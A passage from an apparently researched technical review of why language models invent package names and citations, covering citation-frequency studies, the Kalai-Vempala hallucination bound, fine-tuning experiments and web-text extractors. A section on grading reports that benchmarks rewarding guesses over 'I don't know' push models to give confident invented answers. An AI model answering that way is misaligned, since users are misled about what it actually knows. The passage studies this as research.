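Each tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.2 to the similarity score. The calculation leaves out the 17 invented papers, so it measures how accurately the model reproduces real references, not how often it invents papers.

Niimi also identifies two thresholds. The lower one, about 90 citations, is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the same scores. Niimi says references become almost verbatim at the upper one, roughly 1,000 citations. For example, GPT-4.1 correctly listed all 12 authors for an image recognition paper with 75,567 citations.

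The evidence for the upper threshold is weaker than the description suggests. The extended study places it at 1,248 citations because that was the lowest count among the nearly perfect references, but this does not mean that every reference above it was nearly perfect. At 1,248 citations, the fitted line predicts a similarity of only 0.76. About half of the references were to papers cited more than 818 times, the median, yet no more than 15 were completely correct.

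Some errors involve very famous papers. GPT-4.1 produced "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", dated 2023, which seems to blend two real papers by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with the wording of a survey. The closest real paper has 19,612 citations and appeared in 2020 in volume 63 of its journal. The invented entry gives volume 66, which is the correct volume for 2023. More citations do not do much to prevent such errors when several famous papers have similar titles and authors.

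The extended study also examines the 68 partly correct references field by field. Titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals improved only from about 1,000 citations. Volumes and pages remained unreliable throughout. The accuracy of the year showed no relation to citations, which Niimi attributes to the model guessing when a topic was most active. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asked for recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. All four errors that Niimi prints in detail give 2023 for papers published between 2020 and 2022.

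The format also required the model to return five papers without explanation. It could leave a field blank, but it had no easy way to indicate that it could recall fewer than five. The 17% of references that matched nothing may therefore overstate how often GPT-4.1 would invent a paper if it were free to decline.

### Whether citations stand for frequency in training data

Niimi uses a paper's citation count as a proxy for how often its reference appears in the training data. This is reasonable, since each citing paper normally prints the reference once and famous papers also attract tutorials and blog posts. But Niimi tested only one model in one field and could not count references in the training data directly. Niimi also collected the citation counts in October 2025, while the model's knowledge cutoff is June 2024, so some of the citations came too late to affect the model.

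GPT-4.1 also chose which papers to cite. When models make that choice, they tend to cite famous works. The real papers cited by the ten models in Naser's study had median citation counts between 359 and about 1,130, compared with typical medians of 50 to 100 in the same fields. Niimi's sample therefore provides little evidence about the many papers with few citations.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar pattern in a larger study of 38 models and 8,913 references on 24 topics. In 37 of the models, references were more accurate on topics with more published work. Any threshold also depends on the model's size. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers set in training) and 806 for the version with 405 billion. The figure of 1,000 citations for GPT-4.1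 is therefore unlikely to hold for other models. Smith and colleagues also used a proxy for frequency, the number of scholarly works on each topic, and they say only controlled training experiments could establish that frequency is the cause.

The relation is much weaker when researchers choose the papers. Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, gave 17 open models multiple-choice questions about 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. The correlation between the models' scores and citation counts was only 0.15. Differences between the tasks could explain much of the gap. Recognising an answer is easier than writing one, the papers were new when the models were trained, and one type of question seems to include the title it asks for. Still, the result is a reason not to treat 0.75 as a general figure.

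A more basic limitation of the proxy is that citation counts describe the published literature before any cleaning. If a developer removes bibliographies, a paper's citation count stays the same, but its full reference may almost disappear from the training data. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that different data curation could change how their proxy relates to actual frequency in the training data. They also found that models of the same size could differ in accuracy by up to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cleaning could explain some of that difference, but so could other parts of training, and citation counts cannot separate their effects.

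## Why rare or missing names lead to invention

Models are less accurate on little-cited papers and rarely used functions, but this is only a correlation. To show that scarcity itself causes errors, researchers have to remove text from the training data and retrain the model. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, using trivia questions instead of package names or references.

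### Deleting documents and retraining

The team first counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Questions with few such documents do not seem to be harder in themselves, because on a second set of questions, people who could read the relevant text were most accurate on those with the fewest documents.

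For the experiment, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, the cleaned web corpus. They then chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted all the documents relevant to them (about 30% of C4) and trained a second model on the rest. On questions that originally had many relevant documents, the second model was much less accurate than the first. On questions that had few, the difference was small because both models did poorly. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, but the researchers say this made it only slightly worse overall.

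The experiment is good causal evidence for the second link. It also suggests that a filter would mainly harm names that are common enough to learn before filtering but not afterwards. Deleting a name so rare that the model would not have learned it anyway changes little.

Ordinary cleaning is less thorough than this, since a filter usually leaves some copies of a fact. The team's search was also imprecise. Only about 60% of a sample of 300 documents it had marked as relevant contained useful information. The team scored answers only as right or wrong, so the results don't explain why a model that lacks a fact would invent one.

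### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala (2023) give a statistical reason in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts such as birthdays and excludes sums, which a model could work out. It states that the rate of invention is at least the monofact rate minus the miscalibration, minus two terms that are usually small:

invention rate ≥ MF − Mis(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

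- **Invention rate** is the probability that the model generates a false statement.
- **MF**, the monofact rate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents.
- **Mis(g, p)** is the miscalibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. Here p is how often each statement occurs in the kind of text the training data came from, and g is how often the model generates it. The calculation groups statements that the model generates about equally often, averages p within each group, and measures how far g is from those averages.
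- **s** describes how rare true statements are among plausible ones. False statements outnumber true ones by a factor of at least e^s.
- **n** is the number of training documents.
- **δ** is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.

The last term is less than 7/√n for a guarantee that holds 99% of the time. Suppose the monofact rate is 20%, the miscalibration is 5%, the corpus has a million documents, and there are a billion false statements for every true one. Then at least 14% of the model's statements will be false.

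The monofact rate comes from an estimate of unseen events that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that Kalai and colleagues credit to Alan Turing. Suppose a botanist records 1,000 plants, and 50 species appear only once. The estimated chance that the next plant belongs to a new species is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The reason is that if you set aside each record in turn, its species will be missing from the other 999 in exactly 50 cases.

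The same reasoning applies to facts. If about 5% of the facts in future text will be new, a calibrated model has to give about 5% of its probability to statements that weren't in its training data. The training data doesn't show which of these are true, and far more of them are false than true, so nearly all of that 5% goes to false statements.

No general proof could raise this minimum much. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple, almost perfectly calibrated model that invents no more often than the monofact rate. It usually repeats a memorised fact and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random.

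The proof of the bound relies on five assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a distribution that does not change.
- Each document contains at most one fact of the relevant kind.
- The training data contain no false statements.
- False statements far outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.

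Package names and references fit the fourth assumption well, because there are many more plausible names than real ones. They fit the fifth badly, because anyone who knows of OpenCV would consider `opencv-python` a likelier package name than a random string. A weaker version of the theorem lets some unseen statements be up to r times as likely as the average, but it multiplies the third term by r. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, points out that without the assumption about frequency, the bound depends on the size of the corpus and gives no information once the corpus is large enough.

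Real corpora also break the first assumption because they contain duplicates, and removing the duplicates does not make the remaining documents independent. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding what drives invention than for calculating a rate. Miao and Kearns (2025) used it this way in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* and found that invention increased with the monofact rate in small controlled experiments.

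### What filtering does to the bound

The bound applies to a calibrated model that generates text without a prompt. Calibration here is relative to the kind of text the model was trained on, which is the text left after filtering.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 mentions of packages, one per document, and 60 packages appear only once, so the monofact rate is 6%. If a filter removes those 60 mentions, the rate falls to zero and the bound no longer predicts any invention. But the model can no longer learn those 60 names, and users will still ask about them. A lower monofact rate after filtering is therefore no evidence that the model will invent fewer names in use. Filtering can also raise the rate, because a name that appeared twice becomes a monofact when one of its mentions is removed.

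Kalai and Vempala did not expect their theorem to explain invented references, because few references should occur only once. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several publication indexes. They suggest that limited model capacity may cause the inventions, and that changes to pretraining alone might correct them.

This argument assumes that CVs and index pages reach the training data. These pages are mostly lists, which cleaning often removes. If cleaning removes most of the copies, many references could become monofacts after all. Nobody appears to have measured the monofact rate of references or package names before and after cleaning.

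In their later paper, Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound still assumes that users' questions have the same distribution as the prompts in the training data, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the distributions differ. Filtering can create such a mismatch by making a package rarer in the training data without changing how many people ask how to install it.

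### From a missing name to a guess

Kalai and colleagues explain which errors a model makes by comparing text generation with a simpler task, deciding whether a given string is valid. They imagine a test in which half the strings are valid, half are random errors, and each string is classified by the probability the model gives it. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this test, apart from some usually small corrections. Models rarely misspell words because misspellings are easy to tell from correct spellings, but they get obscure birthdays wrong because a false date looks just like a true one.

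A model that has seen many installation commands has learned that package names are short, mostly lower-case and often hyphenated, and that many contain the name of a library or the word `python`. This is enough to rule out gibberish, but not to tell the real name from one that has the same words in a different order.

The model also has to continue the text. In its training data, `pip install` is almost always followed by a package name, so the model gives nearly all its probability to strings that look like one. If it has not learned the right name, that probability goes to similar strings, such as the import name or a combination of familiar parts. Its output is unlikely to say that the name is unknown, because people rarely write that in the middle of a command. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that written text in general seldom contains retractions such as "actually never mind, I have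 no idea".

Even a model that has partly learned a name may not produce it. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that many systems discard the least probable tokens when they generate text, and that the correct token for a rare fact is often among them. This may be why Spracklen and colleagues saw slightly more invented packages when they restricted models to more probable tokens.

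Removing some of the training text about a name could cause more invention than removing all of it. According to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026), a model that Anthropic studied had an "I don't know" response that was on by default, and a familiar name switched it off. The model tended to invent an answer when the name was familiar but it lacked the requested fact. If package names work the same way, the worst case is a filter that keeps articles about a library but removes its installation command. The library's name would then switch off the "I don't know" response, although the model had not learned what to install. This is an inference, since the finding concerned other kinds of names.

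### Rewards for guessing

These pressures come from pretraining, and later training can counteract them. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never invent anything if it answered questions from a fixed list and replied "I don't know" to all others. Their theorem's bound allows this because such a program is not calibrated in the theorem's sense. Commercial models also become less calibrated after pretraining. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions well before reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers, but less well afterwards. Some recent models rarely invent answers to factual questions. For example, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that rate for Google's unreleased model.

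Kalai and colleagues argue that other models still guess partly because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has narrowed a package name down to three equally likely candidates therefore earns a third of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software. The version of their paper published in *Nature* is titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

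One proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in a test's instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess among three equally likely names would lose almost six points on average. To get the highest expected score, a model should then answer only when its confidence is above 90%.

The paper does not test whether this kind of grading made any particular model invent more. Kang, Wallace and colleagues had already run a small version of that experiment in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They trained Llama 2 7B with reinforcement learning on trivia and multiple-choice questions, giving 2 points for a correct answer and deducting 3 for a wrong one. When they also deducted 3 points for abstaining, the model guessed more often as questions became less familiar,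 but when abstaining carried no penalty, it abstained more often instead. The model had the same gaps in its knowledge in both cases, so the rewards determined whether it invented answers to unfamiliar questions.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model never learned

Fine-tuning a model on example questions and answers can also encourage it to guess. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. One copy was trained on the correct answer to every question, including those the model could not already answer, and it gave more wrong answers as new questions became less familiar. Another was trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and it tended to give that answer to unfamiliar new questions as well.

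The third copy was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but the team assigned them without regard to which questions the model could already answer. It gave that answer about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Developers who add "I don't know" answers to fine-tuning data therefore also have to match them to questions the model can't answer.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on unknown facts can also damage what a model already knows. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

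The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm if training stopped early, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. After 50 passes it had learned them all and become worse at other questions. When the fine-tuning data contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions the model had originally answered reliably was 95.6% at the early stop and 55.8% after 50 passes. The harm also spread to different types of question. For example, learning where unknown places are could make the model worse at naming company founders.

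Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented most of this damage. When trained on a half-known, half-unknown mixture with early stopping, the ordinary version answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The version with "I don't know" answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

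These results suggest how later training could worsen the effects of a filter's deletions. Suppose a filter removes most mentions of a package name, but an example in the fine-tuning data still uses it in an installation command. The example then trains the model to write a specific name it does not know, but would have known without the filter. Enough examples like this could make the model more likely to invent names in general, including names of packages whose mentions the filter left in place.

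This inference appears to be untested. Both studies used older models and short answers, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. The harm may also be avoidable. The developers of Llama 3 reportedly chose fine-tuning examples to match what the model had learned in pretraining. A developer who checks for this match after filtering could get the model to abstain on the missing names.

### Stored but not retrieved

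All of these explanations assume that the model lacks the fact. Calderon and colleagues dispute this for the strongest models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), they tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions per fact and eight responses to each question.

The study separates storing a fact from recalling it. To test storage, the researchers showed the model the original Wikipedia passage up to just before the answer. They counted the fact as stored if the model usually supplied the answer, either by continuing the passage or by answering a question placed at the end of it. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, including two reversed questions whose answer was the subject of the original sentence. The model had to get all four right in most of its responses.

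GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But the strongest models could not directly recall 26% to 34% of the facts, and they still could not recall 11% to 12% when allowed to reason before answering. The difference was clearest for rare facts. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| | Least visited pages | Most visited pages |
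|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Models designed for reasoning used it to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps models recall facts they have already stored.

If package names and references behave the same way, filtering is a minor cause of invention in frontier models. Restoring the deleted text would then help only a little, much less than better retrieval. Spracklen and colleagues found that some models can identify their own invented package names as false, which is some evidence for this.

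But Wikipedia is a poor place to look for the effects of filtering, because developers value it and cleaning steps tend to keep it. The facts in this test are therefore among the least likely to have disappeared from the training data. Even a little-visited article is much more prominent than a package mentioned on two forum pages. The grading was also more lenient than a registry would be, since another model judged whether each answer matched, so the figure of 95% to 98% is probably too high for exact identifiers. Among smaller models, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had failed to store 23% of the facts, and the 1-billion-parameter version 85%.

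Filtering could also cause recall failures. Calderon and colleagues argue that models recall a fact less well when a question differs from the context in which they learned it. A filter might remove the tutorials that explain which package to install for a library but leave the package name in dependency files. The model could then complete a dependency file correctly but give the wrong name when asked how to install the library. Their evidence for this context effect is mixed. Reversing a question reduced GPT-5's recall from 82.9% to 74%, but rewording questions made no significant difference for any model.

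The storage test could help separate these causes for package names. A researcher could show a model an installation guide that stops just before the package name. If the model supplies the right name there but invents one when a user asks, it has probably stored the name, and deletion cannot fully explain the error. If it also gets the name wrong in the guide, the name may have been missing from the training data or too rare for the model to learn.

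## Text extraction and boilerplate removal

Text extraction can drop a package name before any quality filter runs, because the extractor determines which parts of a page's HTML become text. Most large open corpora use a single extractor for every page. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li et al.) reports that Nemotron-CC (an NVIDIA corpus) uses jusText, FineWeb uses Trafilatura and DataComp-LM uses Resiliparse. All three extractors follow hand-written rules, and they differ most on code blocks and tables, where many exact identifiers appear.

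### How the three extractors find boilerplate

Jan Pomikálek described jusText in a doctoral thesis at Masaryk University in Brno, where linguists use the program to clean large text collections. It aims to keep full sentences, according to NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.justext*. Masaryk University's *JusText* lists tables, menus and advertisements among the "non-grammatical" material that the program removes.

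The program splits a page into blocks at the HTML tags that separate paragraphs and similar units. For each block it measures the length, the share of characters inside links, and the share of words that are stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"). docs.rs' *justext 0.1.1*, which documents a version written in Rust, gives the default limits of the Python original:

- A block is boilerplate if links make up more than 20% of its characters.
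- A block of fewer than 70 characters is too short to classify alone, so the result depends on the blocks around it.
- A longer block is boilerplate if fewer than 30% of its words are stopwords.
- A block of more than 200 characters is main content if at least 32% of its words are stopwords.
- Blocks between these limits also depend on their neighbours.

Trafilatura also comes from language research. Barbaresi (2021) presented it while working at a centre for German lexicography. Its aim is broader than jusText's, as it is designed to keep lists, tables and comments as well as sentences. According to its source code, the program finds the part of the page most likely to hold the main text and deletes sections that match a list of unwanted patterns. It then makes two passes through the remaining containers, lists and paragraphs, deleting those with too many links. A separate link test can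 delete a whole table.

Trafilatura recognises code by markers such as a `code` tag or an enclosing element labelled "highlight". If extraction leaves too little text, it searches the page again for paragraphs, code and tables it missed.

Resiliparse has the simplest rules. Its main-content setting removes menus, sidebars, footers, some advertisements and invisible elements, according to Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, and keeps the other visible text whether or not it forms sentences. Some pipelines add a test for sentences. For example, the default settings in NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse* require a stopword share of at least 32%.

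### The OpenCV guide under these rules

The rules and the known faults of each program suggest the following outcomes for the OpenCV guide:

| Part of the page | jusText | Trafilatura | Resiliparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and import commands | Depends on the neighbouring blocks | Kept, but possibly on one line | Kept on separate lines |
| Table of versions | Removed | Kept unless it has too many links, though cells may be empty | Kept, but columns may run together |
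| Reference list | Mostly removed | Kept unless it has too many links | Kept |
| DOI present only in a link's target | Removed | Removed by default | Removed by default |

The install command has 36 characters, and the whole code block has 47. The block is shorter than jusText's limit of 70, so jusText may keep it if it falls between two long paragraphs of prose. jusText is less likely to keep a longer list of commands, because the list exceeds 70 characters and contains almost no stopwords.

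References fail the same test. "Bradski, G. (2000). The OpenCV Library. Dr. Dobb's Journal of Software Tools." has 77 characters and only two obvious stopwords among its twelve words. If the page displays a DOI as a link, the link adds about 40 characters, enough to exceed the 20% limit in any entry shorter than about 200 characters. Journals that add links to Google Scholar or PubMed after each entry also increase the risk that Trafilatura will delete the list.

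Many sites put a DOI in the link target of a word such as "Crossref". Resiliparse and Trafilatura leave out link targets by default, so only the word remains in the training text.

An extractor can keep the text of a code block but still damage it by joining its lines. Li and colleagues found that Trafilatura often does this. The guide's two commands would then read `pip install opencv-python==4.10.0.84 import cv2`. Because pip accepts several package names separated by spaces, the joined line also tells it to install `cv2`. Many such lines would give a model training examples in which the import name appears where a package name belongs. Nobody appears to have counted how often this happens.

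Li and colleagues print an example in which jusText deleted a code sample from a blog post about a Python library. The sample contained the line `from pywsgi import RequestHandler`, but jusText kept the sentence explaining which servers "the above code" works with. The corpus therefore contains a description of the library without the line that imports it. If familiarity with a library's name makes a model more likely to guess, this kind of loss could be worse than losing the whole page.

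In the other example, a table of Pokémon moves, Resiliparse turned a power of 80 and an accuracy of 90% into `08080 09090%`, probably because the page stores a hidden copy of each number for sorting. Trafilatura lost most of the table's cells. Fusing numbers this way does little harm to a description of a game, but it would make a version number useless.

### Pages that survive under only one extractor

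Li and colleagues ran all three extractors on the same Common Crawl pages and then applied the DataComp-LM filters, deduplication and quality classifier to each version. Only 39% of the pages that passed in at least one version passed in more than one. The later steps score the extracted text, so a page can pass with one extractor and fail with another.

If Resiliparse preserves the OpenCV guide's commands and table rows, a later filter might reject the page for not looking like prose. The page might pass if jusText removes those commands and rows, but it would then enter the corpus without its identifiers.

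Chance explains some of the low overlap. When a pipeline finds two near copies of a page, it may keep one copy in the Trafilatura version and the other in the jusText version, and they then count as different pages. But when the team combined the three collections and deduplicated again, the number of tokens fell by only 7% to 8%, so most of the difference seems to be real.

The losses can also affect whole websites. Among domains with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor supplied at least 60% of those pages for 26.7% of domains, and at least 80% for 7.6%. Pages on a documentation site usually share one layout, so an extractor that handles the layout badly could remove the same kind of identifier from every page. Names that appear mainly on that site would be the most affected.

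These differences barely show up in standard benchmark scores. Over three training runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the average score on 22 general tasks was 28.3 with Resiliparse and 28.6 with Trafilatura. A developer who relied on such scores would conclude that the two extractors are interchangeable.

### What trained models lose

To test the effect on tables, Li and colleagues searched the raw HTML for pages with substantial data tables and extracted those pages with each program. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 20% table pages and 80% general web text, then tested them on WikiTableQuestions, where each prompt contains a table and a question about it. The model trained on Resiliparse's text scored 11.9, compared with 3.7 for Trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText. A model trained on twice as much text, all of it general web text, scored 1.1.

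jusText left 21 billion tokens from these pages and Resiliparse left 62 billion, which fits its habit of deleting tables. Trafilatura left 59 billion, nearly as many as Resiliparse, so the amount of text cannot explain its low score. It may have lost cell contents, or its way of laying out tables may be harder to learn from. Resiliparse also came first when the team changed the share of table pages to 10% or 50%, so its lead is unlikely to be a fluke.

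The results for code are closer. The team selected web pages with real code blocks, such as tutorials and forum threads, and measured the models on HumanEval, which asks for short functions in five programming languages. One group of models started from a model that had already trained on 2 trillion tokens and continued for 200 billion more. The other group trained from scratch. In both groups, a quarter of the training text was source code from The Stack v2, and another quarter was code pages where the mixture included them. The scores are the percentage of solutions that worked:

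| Extractor used for the code pages | Continued training | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 25.0 | 18.1 |
| Trafilatura | 24.0 | 18.6 |
| jusText | 21.4 | 16.1 |
| No code pages | 22.5 | 18.9 |

In continued training, code pages helped if the extractor preserved the code, but pages extracted with jusText were worse than ordinary web text. The gain came mainly from Java and C++. The Python score was 28.1 without the code pages and no higher with any version of them. In models trained from scratch, the pages did not help. Li and colleagues suggest that source code is closer to what HumanEval tests, and that a model may need a lot of it before tutorials become useful.

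The team repeated training only for 1-billion-parameter models with two of the extractors, and scores on the general tasks had a standard deviation of about one point. Each 7-billion-parameter result comes from a single run. The one-point gap between Resiliparse and Trafilatura on code could therefore be noise, as could the small advantage of leaving out code pages when training from scratch. The eight-point gap on tables is much harder to explain as noise.

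These experiments partly support the first link. Extractors remove or damage the kind of text that contains identifiers, but nobody counted the identifiers or checked how many survived elsewhere in the corpus. The evidence for the second link is indirect, because the models got worse at tasks that don't require recalling identifiers. WikiTableQuestions provides the table, so a model has to read it but not remember it. HumanEval problems are self-contained functions that a model can write without knowing which package to install. Neither benchmark measures how often models invent identifiers, so these experiments don't test the third link.

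The code experiment also shows why a developer might accept the loss. In the models trained from scratch, replacing a quarter of the training mixture with code pages lowered the MMLU score from 50.7 to 41.8, even when Resiliparse extracted the text. A developer who chose data by MMLU score would leave out these pages and the install commands in them.

Models can invent identifiers even when their training text was not strictly extracted. Ravichander and colleagues found 73 invented package names in the output of OLMo, whose training corpus, Dolma, used neither jusText nor Trafilatura. Li and colleagues say that Dolma used Common Crawl's ready-made text, which keeps most of the boilerplate, while *AICC* lists it under Resiliparse. Neither method has a rule that removes text without sentences.

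### Extraction with a language model

*AICC*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, replaced most of the hand-written rules with a small language model. Its extractor, MinerU-HTML, divides a page into blocks and has a 0.6-billion-parameter model label each one "main" or "other". The program then copies the main blocks from the original HTML and converts them to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings, tables and code. The model can output only the labels, so it cannot invent or misspell a package name while extracting the page.

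Running a model on every page of Common Crawl would take too much compute. MinerU-HTML therefore groups pages that share a layout, runs the model on one page from each group, and turns its labels into rules for the others. Only 0.4% of pages need the model. However, one wrong label on a documentation page could remove the install command, including the package name, from thousands of similar pages.

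The team built WebMainBench to measure extraction, using 7,887 pages on which people had marked the main content. The annotators counted the reference section of an academic paper as main content, though jusText's rules would reject most of it. For a subset of 545 pages rich in code, tables and formulas, the team compared each extracted code block with the correct one. They calculated the score by dividing the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracting the result from 1.

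| Extractor | Code blocks | Tables | All text on pages with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU-HTML | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Trafilatura | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Resiliparse | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.65 |

The table score compares how rows and cells are arranged, and the last column measures shared five-word sequences on the full benchmark's code pages.

Resiliparse usually omits the marks that Markdown places around a code block, which makes the code hard to tell from the surrounding text. Its code score of 0.06 therefore does not mean that it deleted 94% of the code. On all the text of pages with code, it did slightly better than Trafilatura. Its table score of 0.02 is similarly misleading, because the model trained on Resiliparse's text was by far the best in the table experiment by Li and colleagues. These scores depend heavily on formatting, so they are a poor guide to whether the extractor kept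 the words.

Identifiers can also be wrong or missing even when the similarity score is high. One wrong character in the 36-character install command would still give a similarity of 0.97, but the command would fail or install something else. An extractor could average 0.91 by copying most code blocks perfectly and losing a few entirely, or by making small errors in many. To check package names, a developer would need to count exact matches.

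The same people built MinerU-HTML, WebMainBench and the training corpus, which may have favoured their tool. On WebMainBench as a whole, MinerU-HTML scored 0.82 and Trafilatura 0.64. On a collection of older benchmarks from other groups, they scored 0.80 and 0.78. Those benchmarks use plain text as the correct answer, so the gap may also be smaller because they give no credit for Markdown.

*AICC* also compares models trained on text from two extractors, MinerU-HTML and Trafilatura. The team ran both extractors on the same two Common Crawl snapshots, applied the same filters and deduplication to the results, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 62 billion tokens from each. The average score on 13 benchmarks was 50.82% with MinerU-HTML and 49.74% with Trafilatura.

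The gain is probably real but small. The MinerU-HTML model was ahead 14 of the 15 times the team tested both models during training. But its score fell by 0.8 points and rose by 1.0 between neighbouring tests late in training, and the team reports no repeat runs. The design is close to a direct test of the filtering hypothesis, because only the extractor differs between the models. The 13 benchmarks, though, cover general knowledge, reasoning and reading, and none measures how often a model invents package names or references. Counting these in the two models' output would be an easy first test of whether the choice of extractor affects them.

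### A false term from misread columns

Text conversion can also add false strings to a corpus. The best-known suspected case is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025. A Russian chemist who looks for fraudulent papers noticed it in 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who also investigates research fraud, then found a two-column article from 1959 with "vegetative" in the left column opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. He speculated that a program had read straight across both columns and that an AI model had later picked up the phrase.

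Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, tested part of this idea by giving several models passages from the original papers and checking how each continued them. GPT-3 consistently produced the false phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

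The phrase may also have come from a translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. Snoswell and colleagues attribute the phrase's appearance in two papers from 2017 and 2019 to this error. Both papers are older than GPT-3, so the model could have learned the phrase from them instead of from the misread columns. The use of passages from the original papers makes the columns a more likely source, but OpenAI has not published the training data needed to confirm this.

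The case therefore shows that models can learn a false term and repeat it for years, but it only suggests that faulty conversion created the term. It also involved scanned pages, not HTML, and the phrase is not an exact identifier. The suspected mechanism is still relevant because Resiliparse sometimes joins neighbouring columns in web tables. If it joined a package name to the word in the next cell, the training data would contain a false name, and a model that repeated that name would be reproducing its data accurately. Restoring deleted text would not fix this kind of error.

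### Recovering the lost text

The simplest remedy is to run several extractors and combine the results. Li and colleagues extracted each page with Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, then kept one version of every page that had at least one version pass the filters. This gave up to 71% more tokens than Resiliparse alone, or up to 58% more after another round of deduplication. The 71% gain depends on a looser quality threshold for Trafilatura and jusText. With the original threshold for all three, the gain was about 46%. General benchmark scores stayed roughly the same.

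The extra text was more useful when data was scarce. The team trained 1-billion-parameter models on a quarter of the smallest pool, so the Resiliparse model repeated its text 15 times. It scored 30.8 on the general tasks, while models trained on the best combined collections repeated their text about nine times and reached 33.5.

Combining extractors recovers pages, but not necessarily the identifiers on them. If only the jusText version of the guide passes the filters, the guide enters the corpus without its table and perhaps without its install command. For cases where several versions pass, Li and colleagues tried choosing one at random and choosing in a fixed order, with Resiliparse first, then Trafilatura, then jusText. The fixed order is safer for code and tables, since a random choice would sometimes discard a version with the commands and keep one without them.

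A developer could also choose the extractor by type of page. Li and colleagues found code and table pages with classifiers that work on raw HTML, so a pipeline could run the classifiers before extraction, send those pages to Resiliparse or MinerU-HTML, and use a stricter extractor for news and essays. Li and colleagues did not test such a rule, and they note that newer versions of the extractors may correct some of the faults they found. Keeping link targets is easier, because Resiliparse already has a setting for it. The setting would add many useless addresses from ordinary links, so a developer might turn it on only for reference lists, where the target is often the DOI.

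## Hand-written rules, masking and rewriting

Once an extractor has produced plain text, most pipelines apply hand-written rules, such as a minimum number of words per page. Some also replace personal data with placeholders, leave out certain file types, or have a language model rewrite the text. Developers often publish these steps in enough detail to work out what happens to a package name or a reference, but nobody appears to have measured the effect of any of them on how often a model invents identifiers. The available evidence is therefore mostly about the first link, removal, with little about the other two.

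### C4's rules for single lines

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built the C4 corpus to train a model for tasks such as translation, summarisation and question answering. They thought source code was unlikely to help with these tasks, so their rules remove it along with menus and error messages:

- Keep a line only if it ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
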